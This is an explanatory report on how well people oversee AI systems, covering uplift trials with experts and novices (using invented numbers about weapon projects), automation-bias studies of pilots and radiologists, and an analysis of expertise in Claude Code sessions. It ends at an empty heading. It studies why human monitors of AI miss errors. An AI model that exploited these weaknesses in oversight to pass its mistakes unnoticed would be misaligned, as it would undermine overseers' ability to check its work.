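Righetti also wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now. These will be harder to run than novice trials because teams of experts are difficult to recruit, success in original research is difficult to define, and the work needs more oversight. Experts also vary more than novices, so random assignment may leave small groups poorly matched. To avoid this, the same experts could work both with and without the model, as the novices who answered the written questions in the computer study did. Half of them could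 use the model first, although something learned in the first task may help with the second.

### Does expert uplift matter more than novice uplift?

Experts may get dangerous help from a model well before novices can, in which case trials with novices would reveal the danger late. Some past attackers were also highly trained. People with graduate degrees led the biological weapons programme of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, and American investigators attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory. But novices far outnumber experts, so a small increase in each novice's chance of success could add more danger in total.

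A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how both points can be right. Suppose a project has ten necessary steps, and success at one doesn't affect the others. Without AI, a novice has a 30% chance of success at each step, while an expert has a 95% chance at eight steps and a 20% chance at the two outside their field. One model raises the novice's chance at every step, and the expert's chance at the two weak steps, to 60%. A better model raises them to 80%.

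| | Novice completes the project | Expert completes the project |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | less than 0.001% | 2.7% |
| With the first model | 0.6% | 24% |
| With the better model | 11% | 42% |

The first model multiplies the novice's chance of success by about a thousand and the expert's by nine, but it raises the expert's chance by 21 percentage points and the novice's by only 0.6. It therefore adds more expected successes among novices than among experts only if more than about 35 novices try for every expert. With the better model, the threshold is about four.

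On these assumptions, a trial with experts gives earlier warning, but the danger from novices can grow quickly afterwards. The result changes if AI can't help with practical skills. If the novice's chance of success stays at 30% on two of the ten steps, the chance of completing all ten is only 1.5% even with the better model. About 26 novices would then have to try for every expert before novices added more successful attempts than experts.

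Nobody knows how many experts or novices would try, so the calculation can't be used to determine which group matters more. It supports testing experts first when the aim is early warning, and testing novices as well before deciding how much access the general public should have. Comparing the groups only by the ratio of their success rates with and without AI would be misleading, because the novice's ratio is enormous when the expert is still 40 times as likely as the novice to succeed.

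## Pilots and operators monitoring automated systems

Anyone who relies on an AI system has to notice when it is wrong. Most of the theory about why people fail to notice comes from research on pilots and machine operators, much of it from the 1990s, when airliners already had computers that monitored the engines and planned the route. Those systems were far simpler than language models, which made them easier to study. Researchers could decide when the automation would fail and count how many people caught it.

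### Relying too much or too little

*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) distinguishes the use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Use means that an operator voluntarily switches automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Abuse is when designers and managers automate part of a job without considering how well people can do the rest. Operators are left with whatever the machine can't do, which encourages both misuse and disuse. A modern example of abuse might be a company that asks employees to approve a model's work but doesn't give them the time or knowledge to check it.

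Parasuraman and Riley attribute disuse mainly to false alarms, which designers often cause by forgetting how rare the danger is. Suppose a fault occurs on one flight in 1,000, and an alarm detects 99% of faults but also goes off on 1% of normal flights. Over 100,000 flights, it would give 99 real warnings and 999 false ones, so about 91% of its warnings would be false. A pilot who learned to ignore this badly designed alarm would be acting sensibly, but would sometimes ignore a real fault.

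People respond differently to an automated aid that misses faults than to one that gives false alarms. In simulated drone flights, Dixon and Wickens found that people whose aid often missed faults watched the gauges more closely and neglected their other tasks. People whose aid often gave false alarms began to ignore it.

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of misuse and disuse of automation. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

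Lee and See argue that people rely on trust when a system is too complicated to understand fully. Trust can rest on how well the system performs, how it works, or why its designers built it. The aim is calibrated trust, which matches what the system can do.

This is a sensible aim, but a person's trust can match a system's average accuracy and still be wrong for every task. If a system is right 99% of the time on one kind of question and 61% on another, and the two kinds are equally common, someone who expects it to be right 80% of the time is correct overall. But they trust its answers to the first kind too little and its answers to the second far too much.

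### Why steady automation makes people less alert

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people used a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions. The share of malfunctions the routine detected was constantly high or constantly low for some participants, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

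After about 20 minutes, people whose automated routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching the malfunctions it missed than people whose routine varied in reliability. Some of the constant routines were poor, so this wasn't just a comparison between good and bad automation. Changes in reliability seem to have kept people alert.

When monitoring was their only task, people caught malfunctions very well, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. This suggests that when they did miss malfunctions, it was because they were busy with something else, and that an overseer can know what a malfunction looks like and still miss it.

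### Missed events and wrong instructions

An omission error is a failure to notice a problem because an automated aid didn't report it. A commission error is following an aid's wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it. In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the best-known experiment on these errors. Skitka describes it in detail in *Automation*, her final report to NASA on the research.

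Eighty students kept a moving target centred with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges, which produced 100 events that needed a response. Half the students had an aid that pointed out events and gave instructions for responding to them. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
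| Correct responses to the 88 events where the aid worked | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the six that the aid didn't report | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 | none given |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid improved performance overall. It led to about 11 more correct responses when it worked and about six fewer when it failed. Assuming people kept behaving the same way, it would have had to fail on more than about one event in five to do more harm than good. But this calculation treats all events as equally important, and in a real cockpit the few that the aid gets wrong could include the most important one.

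The aid was right 94% of the time, both in reporting events and in giving instructions, but on average the students estimated both figures at about 82%. By Lee and See's standard, they trusted it slightly too little. They still followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions, even though accurate gauges and a map on the same screen contradicted the instructions, so better calibration alone would not have prevented these errors.

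The students' opinions of the aid were still somewhat related to their errors. Those who thought it gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors of both kinds, while those who felt it had taken over some of their responsibility made more. These are correlations among 39 people, so they don't show that changing someone's attitude would change their behaviour.

Skitka then tested some obvious remedies with 144 students, who worked either alone or in pairs. One group learned that they could check the aid's instructions, and another that they had to. A third group also learned about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. Half the participants saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

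Having a partner, being told to check or seeing the prompt made no significant difference. Learning about the errors reduced the number of wrong instructions people followed to 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 after the normal training, but didn't reduce the number of events they missed. The partners also had multiplication problems to do, so the experiment doesn't show what a partner with no other task would have caught.

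### Professional pilots

Professionals have more training and more at stake than students in a simple simulator, but they can also be misled by automation. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots who were used to highly computerised cockpits. When an automated warning reported an engine fire that no other instrument confirmed, every pilot shut down the engine, although it was working normally.

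Shutting down the engine might have been a reasonable precaution, since an engine fire is extremely dangerous and most airliners can fly with one engine shut down. But caution doesn't explain why some pilots remembered other signs of a fire that had never appeared. In a later experiment with two-person crews, two crews left the engine running, and they knew that no other instrument had supported the warning. An overseer who says they checked the evidence may therefore be sincere but wrong.

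Mosier and colleagues also tried making pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. However, pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. This may mean that pilots' own sense of responsibility is more effective than an instruction from a researcher, or that careful people feel more responsible.

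The problem also occurs without dramatic warnings. In other experiments, pilots noticed fewer engine malfunctions, and air traffic controllers noticed fewer conflicts between aircraft, when they had automated support than when they did the same tasks manually.

### Attention or judgement?

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review of research from aviation, medicine and the military, Parasuraman and Manzey argue that complacency and bias both come from how people allocate attention. Someone with several tasks gives less attention to the one that a machine handles well. This seems wise because usually nothing goes wrong. When the machine fails, the person may not look at the relevant instrument, or may look without taking in what it shows.

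Research by Manzey and colleagues supports the second possibility. People who avoided commission errors had looked longer at the information that exposed those errors, but some people who made the errors had looked at it too. Recording whether an overseer opened a file or glanced at a gauge would therefore be a poor test of whether they checked it.

Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that these failures occur in both novices and experts, and that simple practice or instructions don't remove them. This fits their theory, since experts may know what a reading means but still not pay attention to it. Skitka's lesson about the two kinds of error helped somewhat. People who received it followed about a third fewer wrong instructions, but still followed more than two out of six.

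Mosier and Skitka had put more emphasis on judgement, arguing that people use the automation's answer as a shortcut instead of looking for evidence. The two explanations overlap but suggest different remedies. If attention is the problem, a better display or a lighter workload should help. If people accept the machine's answer too quickly, making them form their own view before they see it should help more.

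Moray and colleagues raised the more basic objection that people may be right to give a reliable system little attention, since watching it constantly would take time away from things more likely to go wrong. But a person who follows this principle with extremely reliable automation would hardly monitor it at all, even when a rare failure could kill someone.

### Knowing the task and knowing the system

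A simple rule shows how this argument depends on expertise. Checking an output is worthwhile if

f·d·L > k

where f is the chance that the output is wrong, d is the chance that this person's check would reveal the error, L is the loss that catching it would prevent, and k is the cost of checking. With invented numbers, let L be £1,000, k £5 and f 2%. An expert who would catch 80% of errors gains £16 on average from a £5 check. A novice who would catch 20% gains only £4, so checking isn't worth the trouble. If f falls to 0.5%, the expert's expected gain is also only £4, and even the expert should stop.

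Task expertise mainly increases d, and it may also reduce k because experts know where to look. Experience with a particular system instead changes a person's estimate of f. A regular user may learn where the system tends to fail, but if failures are rare or hard to see, the user may learn to stop checking.

A good record is also weaker evidence than it feels. A system that fails independently 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 100 uses without a mistake, so a user who has seen 100 correct answers can't rule out a 3% failure rate. At that rate, the expert in the example would gain £24 from each check.

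The evidence that task expertise protects people from over-relying on automation is weaker than one might expect. Less experienced radiologists have followed wrong advice more often than experienced ones, but the advice reduced accuracy in both groups. People who are more confident in their own monitoring tend to be less complacent, but they aren't necessarily more skilled, and their confidence can make them worse at managing their workload. In an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, people looking for camouflaged soldiers were more likely to rely on an aid when it was more accurate than they were. If people generally compare themselves with the system like this, experts should rely on it less.

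However, Mosier and colleagues found in one study that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors. Experienced airline pilots know more about flying, but they have also spent more years with automation that nearly always worked. Flying hours combine both kinds of experience, so the finding doesn't show that knowledge of the task makes people careless. It is consistent with familiarity with automation offsetting some of the benefit of that knowledge.

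To separate the effects of expertise from those of familiarity with a system, researchers would need to test both new and long-term users, with experts and novices in each group. None of these experiments did so, so it is still risky to assume that a professional who has used a tool for years oversees it better than an equally qualified newcomer.

### What carries over to language models

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds evidence of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's wrong answers, in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. It says that the bias's strength and persistence seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. The evidence it cites from aviation and monitoring tasks comes from older systems that did not use AI. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across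 Task Difficulty* that it is still unclear how much of that research applies to language models.

Skitka's students could discover any mistake by checking the simulator's gauges, which they knew were always right. A person reading a language model's legal summary or data analysis often has no such reference, and has to know the subject or find someone who does. The simulator experiments may therefore underestimate how much domain expertise matters with language models, because checking the gauges took little expertise.

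This applies especially to omissions. When an automated aid fails to report a fault, anyone who checks the gauge can still see the abnormal reading. But if a model's summary of a contract leaves out a dangerous clause, nothing in the summary shows that it is missing. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) argues that a model focused on a particular task may leave out a safety-critical signal it would otherwise report, and that people who trust the model too much won't challenge the omission. Readers are much more likely to notice an omission if they already know what a complete answer should contain.

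#### Irregular mistakes

Language models are less consistent than most cockpit instruments. Based on the 1993 experiment, this might keep users alert, but only if they notice the variation. A novice who can't recognise a model's mistakes may think an erratic system is steady. This is a serious possibility, because Potts and Sudhof found that most failures among the least fluent ChatGPT users were invisible.

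Anthis and colleagues tested how people react when they do see an AI tool's mistakes. They showed 577 American adults ten of the tool's attempts to draw a diagram. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants could then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a 50-cent reward if it drew the right diagram.

The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. A risk-neutral person who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the same rate would have bid about 45, 35 and 25 cents. So participants bid less than the demonstrations seemed to justify, especially for the best tool, and their bids varied little despite large differences in reliability. But they may have had good reason to bid low, because they had to write their own prompts and might have expected to do worse than the demonstrations.

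Earlier research had found that people lose more trust in a system when it fails at something easy. In this experiment, the average bid was 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, a difference that could easily be chance. People may not mind strange mistakes if the pattern is easy to learn, as it was here, but a language model's mistakes often follow no obvious pattern. The experiment measured whether people wanted to use the tool, not whether they could catch its errors, so it provides little evidence about oversight.

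#### Fluent explanations

Unlike a cockpit warning light, a language model can give reasons for its conclusion. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that fluent explanations make a model's advice seem more credible. It also cites Passi and Vorvoreanu's 2022 review of about 60 studies of over-reliance on AI, which found that users tend to adopt advice without checking it adequately.

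According to the research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A worked solution to a maze, for example, is much easier to check than to find. This suggests that the same explanation could help an expert and mislead a novice. An accountant can quickly compare a model's reasoning about a tax deduction with the rules, while someone who doesn't know the rules can judge only whether the reasoning sounds plausible. This is an inference, though, because the research compares easy and hard checks, not experts and novices.

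*Trusting the Tool* also reports that over-reliance falls when people have to decide before they see the AI's recommendation. This is practical for a diagnosis or a yes-or-no question, but much less so for a 20-page report or a computer program, because writing one's own version first would remove most of the reason for using the model.

#### From advice to action

Automation can direct people's attention, suggest a diagnosis, recommend an action or carry it out. Aviation researchers have found that failures can have more serious consequences the further automation goes along this scale. Operators also become less involved in the work, and so less aware of what is happening.

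Someone who supervises an agent for several hours while doing other work is much more like a pilot monitoring an engine than a person asking a chatbot one question at a time is. The chatbot user chose the question and will probably read the answer. The supervisor has competing tasks and a system that usually works, which are the conditions under which people in the 1993 experiment missed failures. The supervisor may also have to find the mistake in a long record of the agent's work, without a gauge to show that anything is wrong.

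## Doctors given wrong advice by an AI system

The people in the flight simulators had a gauge that was always right, but a radiologist who checks an AI system's reading of a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) does not, so domain expertise should matter more.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested this with 27 radiologists. Each radiologist read 50 mammograms and gave every one a BI-RADS category, part of a standard system that helps doctors decide what to do next. Every mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system, but the researchers controlled which suggestions were wrong. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

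The table shows each group's results, size and average experience. The sizes come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), and the average experience comes from AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023).

| Radiologists | Number | Average experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
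|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made a large difference only when the AI's suggestions were wrong. The very experienced radiologists correctly rated about 5.5 of those 12 mammograms on average, which is still fewer than half, compared with 2.4 for the inexperienced ones. When the suggestions were right, all three groups rejected about a fifth of them.

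If the percentages cover only the second set of 40 mammograms, the very experienced radiologists rated about 71% correctly overall and the inexperienced radiologists about 62%. Someone who copied every AI suggestion would have scored 70%. The very experienced radiologists also did barely better than copying, and the inexperienced ones, like the hesitant novice in the worked illustration, did worse.

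The study included only five very experienced radiologists, so the size of their advantage is uncertain, though the 26-point gap is large compared with the spread within each group. The rate of wrong suggestions was also artificial. An AI system that is wrong 30% of the time gives people many chances to become suspicious, so radiologists might be less alert with a system that rarely fails. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than real ones.

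According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledge a more basic limitation, which is that they didn't compare these results with reading without AI. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were unusually hard, some of the drop in accuracy would have happened without the AI. The very experienced radiologists may also have done better on them because they were better at reading mammograms, not because they were more sceptical of the AI.

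A newer study, *Automation bias in action* by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, included the missing comparison with unaided reading. It tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience, as they read mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026), the 60 cases included 14 cancers that the AI missed. The median share of these cancers that readers caught fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

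However, readers did better with AI on 14 normal mammograms that it had wrongly flagged, correctly dismissing 39% with AI and 21% without it. Both changes mean that readers sent fewer women for further tests in the second round, which was always the one with AI. A general shift towards fewer referrals between rounds could therefore explain part of both results.

The readers looked at the missed cancer cases in almost the same way as before, fixing their eyes on a spot 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. Such a small change seems unlikely to explain why they missed nearly half the cancers they had been catching. They may have looked at the tumours and dismissed them, although these averages don't show exactly where they looked.

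Another experiment, by Pesapane and colleagues, found a smaller effect of experience. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* reports that the least experienced radiologists followed wrong AI advice in 41.7% of cases and the most experienced in 30.0%. These percentages would match 25 and 18 cases out of 60, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Doctors trained to use language models

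*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in mid-2025. The 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual sources.

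The researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations that half the doctors received for three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician calls the errors clinically significant and says that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. Doctors given the flawed recommendations averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. Their first choice of diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others.

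The advice was flawed in only half the cases. If the doctors' performance on the other half was unaffected, they scored about 28 points lower on the cases with flawed advice. That is a large effect for people who were free to ignore the model and had recently learned to question it.

However, the study compared good advice with bad advice, and no group worked without AI. The 14-point difference therefore combines the harm from wrong recommendations with the loss of right ones. A doctor who rejected every flawed recommendation might still have scored lower than a colleague who received useful ones. The study also had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the problem, though it evidently didn't solve it.

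### When an explanation helps

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared how lay people and doctors responded to different explanations of an AI system's diagnosis. *Nature Medicine* published it in August 2026.

The 623 lay participants each classified 12 photographs as showing either a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of the 12. Some participants saw only its prediction and confidence level. Others also saw a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the prediction, a set of similar images, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images.

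Written explanations had the strongest effect both when the AI was right, raising accuracy by 13.4 points, and when it was wrong, lowering accuracy by 21.1 points. With the prediction alone, accuracy rose by 8.6 points when the AI was right and fell by 14.6 points when it was wrong. People also trusted written explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor.

Overall, written explanations still helped the most, with an improvement of 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone, because the AI was usually right. If people's behaviour stayed the same, a written explanation would be better than the prediction alone unless the AI was wrong more than about 42% of the time. But missing a melanoma is much worse than worrying about a harmless mole, and most of the improvement came from recognising harmless moles.

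The researchers gave 153 primary care doctors the harder task of naming the skin disease in each photograph without a list of options. Working alone, the doctors put the right disease first only 11.5% of the time. AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points, and wrong AI predictions had almost no effect on their accuracy. Orson Xu, the study's lead author, explains in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a non-expert uses the explanation to form an opinion.

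That may be true, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The doctors' accuracy could not fall much from 11.5%, and when the AI was wrong, most of them would probably have been wrong without it.

Xu and colleagues partly addressed the difference between the tasks by giving the doctors' task to 320 medical students. The share of "deferential" participants, defined as those who were right only in cases where the AI was also right, was about 7 percentage points higher among the students than among the doctors. But this measure doesn't separate deference from lack of knowledge, because someone who ignored the AI and didn't know the answers to the cases it got wrong would receive the same label.

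The doctors also left much of the AI's good advice unused. The AI was right in about 79% of their cases, but with its help they put the right disease first only about a third of the time and among their top three about 60% of the time. So they may often have added the AI's suggestion to their list without fully believing it.

These results complicate a common proposal for reducing over-reliance, which is to show people why the AI reached its conclusion. In the experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, heatmaps cut how often radiologists followed wrong advice from 36.1% to 17.8%. Heatmaps did not protect the lay people in Xu's study, whose accuracy fell by 15.3 points when the AI was wrong, slightly more than with the prediction alone. A heatmap is probably more useful to someone who can tell whether the highlighted area is suspicious.

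The other proposal is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. The radiologists in Pesapane's study did this, but still abandoned a correct first reading in 33.9% of the cases where the AI then gave wrong advice, so committing first offered little protection. In Xu's study, seeing the AI's answer first made more of the doctors who received written explanations defer to it, but the order made no significant difference to final accuracy in either group.

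### Doctors who discount right answers

Doctors who ignore an AI system avoid its bad advice but also lose its good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

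Some doctors may never have obtained GPT-4's better answers, so this gap doesn't necessarily mean that they saw the right answers and rejected them. The doctors had no training in prompting, while the researchers had carefully developed the prompt they used to test GPT-4 alone. The scoring also gave points for listing evidence for and against each diagnosis, which a model can do quickly and thoroughly. The model's score came from only three attempts at the six cases, so the size of its advantage is uncertain.

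The estimates are too imprecise to show that the benefit depended on seniority or familiarity with the model. The estimated benefit was 0.5 points for fully qualified doctors and 3 points for those still in specialist training. It was 5 points for doctors who used language models more than once a month and slightly negative for the rest.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) gives better evidence that doctors discount good advice, because the AI's predictions appeared on screen and nobody had to write a prompt. In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, but giving them its predictions did not improve their performance on average. Their estimates did move about 18% closer to the AI's.

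Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement. The radiologists also treated the two as independent evidence, although both were based largely on the same X-ray.

An invented example shows why the second mistake matters. Suppose that a disease is present in half of all patients. A radiologist sees a shadow and estimates an 80% chance of disease, or odds of 4 to 1. The AI also estimates 80%, because of the same shadow. Since both estimates rest on the same evidence, the chance is still 80%. If the evidence were independent, the radiologist could multiply the odds to get 16 to 1, or about 94%. A radiologist who wrongly treats the estimates as independent can therefore become overconfident even while giving the AI's estimate too little weight.

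The AI's help improved accuracy when the system was confident that a disease was absent, but reduced accuracy when its predictions were uncertain. This casts doubt on one of Dratsch's proposed safeguards, showing radiologists how confident the system is. Agarwal's radiologists had this information, along with 50 practice examples, and still combined it badly with their own judgement.

The researchers calculated that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help, unless radiologists learn to combine the AI's output with their own judgment better. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, and the physician Eric Topol have also called for separate roles for radiologists and AI, according to RSNA (2025). This separation weakens oversight because nobody checks the cases that go to the AI alone.

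Medical Economics (2026) cites a review of 52 clinical studies in which doctors working with AI did no better than AI alone. It also reports that people often override algorithms even after learning that the algorithms are more accurate, and that highly trained experts do this most. This habit could help experts catch errors, but it could also lead them to reject good advice.

### Are years of practice a good measure?

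Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed data on 140 radiologists from Agarwal's experiment. The effect of AI varied considerably between them, but having more than six years' experience didn't predict who would benefit, and neither did specialising in chest radiology or having used AI tools before. A link between experience and how well doctors supervise AI would be useful to hospitals and regulators, because they can easily find out how long someone has practised.

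Even skill at reading the X-rays without AI was a poor predictor of how much AI helped a radiologist. Weaker radiologists initially seemed to gain more because of regression to the mean, and the relationship was no longer statistically significant when Yu and colleagues measured skill and benefit on separate cases. Radiologists who were better without AI were generally still better with it.

Other studies have found that inexperienced readers gain more from AI. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, describes one in which AI helped readers with less than five years' experience detect lung nodules about as well as those with ten or more. Many of the studies in the review had only one reader at a given level of experience, so their results could reflect that person's ability rather than their experience. Yu's sample is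 much larger, but its estimates are still too imprecise to rule out a modest effect of experience.

Yu's result can be consistent with the mammography experiment because benefiting from AI is different from catching its errors. Suppose that, over 100 cases, AI corrects ten of a junior radiologist's mistakes and causes six new ones, while it corrects five of a senior radiologist's mistakes and causes one. Both end up with four more correct answers, although the AI misled the junior six times as often. Experience could therefore help radiologists catch AI errors without predicting how much they benefit from AI overall.

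Yu's data do show that bad AI predictions misled radiologists in general. When the AI's estimate was off by more than 80 points on a scale from 0 to 100, the radiologists' estimates were on average almost 17 points further from the truth than without AI. This average covers radiologists with different amounts of experience, so it doesn't show which of them were misled least.

Years of practice are at best a weak sign that a doctor will catch an AI system's mistakes. A doctor may have spent those years doing little of the relevant work. The primary care doctors in Xu's study averaged six years' experience but rarely recognised the skin diseases from a photograph. Practice also brings confidence and, increasingly, familiarity with AI, and either could change how closely a doctor checks the system's advice. Years of practice also don't show whether a skill has since faded, as it has among some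 endoscopists who use AI.

Yu and colleagues suggest measuring how each radiologist responds to AI on cases that resemble their real patients. To measure how well radiologists catch the AI's errors, the test would need to include both correct and incorrect advice, because a radiologist who rejected all advice would catch every error. Radiologists would also need to read comparable cases without AI, to show whether they missed an error because they trusted the AI or because they didn't know the answer.

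A short test would still be a poor measure of how well an individual doctor catches errors. Someone who catches 45% of errors in the long run could easily catch from three to eight in a test with 12. With 100 errors, the score would usually fall between 35 and 55. But if the AI were wrong in a more realistic 5% of cases, a test with 100 errors would need 2,000 cases. Testers could shorten it by making errors more frequent, but doctors might then become more suspicious than they are at work.

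## People directing AI agents in programming and data analysis

Most of the doctors in those experiments only had to judge a recommendation. Someone who directs an agent also decides what to ask for, when to step in and when the work is finished, so expertise can affect the result at more points. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines the role of expertise in about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The sessions involved about 235,000 people and took place between October 2025 and April 2026.

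### Expertise in Claude Code sessions

In a typical session, the user sends about four prompts, and after each one the agent carries out a chain of actions such as reading files, editing code and running programs. Anthropic had a model read each transcript and list the meaningful decisions. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it.

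The model also rated the user's expertise in the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It based the rating on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round. The rating covers only the user's knowledge of that task, so an experienced programmer asking a first question about an unfamiliar language counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never programmed can count as an expert by telling Claude exactly which rules a bookkeeping program must enforce and noticing a case the program gets wrong.

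Anthropic used a model to judge whether users had achieved their goals. "Verified success" also required hard evidence in the transcript, such as passing tests, saved changes that matched the request, or the user's explicit confirmation. Anthropic left out the roughly 8% of sessions without a clear goal. It compared sessions from the same month that had the same kind of work, subject and estimated value, and separated users in software jobs from everyone else.

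| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate and above |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success in sessions that ran into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Abandoned without any code, in sessions that ran into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, which suggests that a working knowledge of the subject is enough to get most of the benefit. But the model's success ratings were based largely on what happened in the session, so a session can count as a success even if the user never noticed a mistake that an expert would have avoided.

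A typical expert prompt led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a typical novice prompt. The gaps shrink when Anthropic controls for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family. Each step up the expertise scale then goes with 9% more actions and 13% more text. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41% more actions and 63% more text, down from raw differences of 140% and over 400%. Longer chains of actions aren't necessarily better, since an expert may be asking for more at once.

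Having a software job made little difference. People in software occupations reached verified success in 30% of sessions and everyone else in 26%. In sessions that produced code, the figures were 34% and 29%, and each of the ten largest occupational groups was within seven percentage points of software workers. Managers did slightly better than software workers, perhaps because they are used to directing others. They may also be more likely to tell Claude that they got what they wanted, which counts as evidence of success.

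A lawyer who builds a program to find missing clauses in contracts knows what the program should look for, so domain expertise could still matter a great deal. These results also don't show that the average lawyer could build such a program. Lawyers who choose to use a programming agent are probably unusual, and Anthropic could infer an occupation in only about 70% of sessions.

### Two ratings from one transcript

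The main weakness of this analysis is that the ratings of expertise and success come from the same text. If a user asks Claude to run tests, the request can raise the expertise rating, and the passing tests then count as evidence of success. As an invented example, suppose that users who ask for tests and users who don't both succeed in 80% of sessions, but hard evidence of success appears in 40% of the first group's successful sessions and 20% of the second group's. The rates of verified success would be 32% and 16%, close to the gap that Anthropic found, even though both groups succeeded equally often.

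This can't be the whole explanation, because the rate of partial success, which doesn't require hard evidence, still differed by about 14 points. But a model also judged partial success from the same transcript. When a session goes badly, Claude may have to correct the user more often, which makes the user look less knowledgeable. Anthropic could reduce this problem by rating expertise from the first prompt alone or by testing users before they start.

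The expertise rating also mixes domain expertise with skill at using AI. Giving precise directions and asking for checks are AI-use skills in any subject. Anthropic concludes that domain expertise makes people more effective with the tool, but some people it rated as experts may just have been good at working with agents.

The data are also observational. Anthropic's adjustments make the comparison fairer, but they can't account for how much a user cared about the result. Someone trying out an agent on a whim may write a vague prompt and leave after the first error, which would look like a novice failing.

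Anthropic sells Claude Code, and outsiders can't examine the private transcripts. Its conclusion that agents make expertise more useful instead of replacing it also suits a company whose customers are skilled workers. Anthropic did publish its definitions, and it acknowledges that it can't see whether anyone used the code afterwards. It reports that its classifiers agreed with a stronger model in most sessions, but the classifiers and the stronger model could share the same errors.

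Researchers can check some of these patterns in public data. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to publish them. They used models to label success and user type, and warn against taking those labels at face value.

Their dataset also misses some failures because it excludes sessions in which the user abandoned the agent's output entirely. The average success rating was 73 out of 100. If abandoned sessions made up another 20% of the total and scored zero, the average would be 59. In Anthropic's data, novices abandoned troubled sessions far more often than others did, so omitting those sessions would probably make novices look more successful than they are.

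### Predicting who will leave

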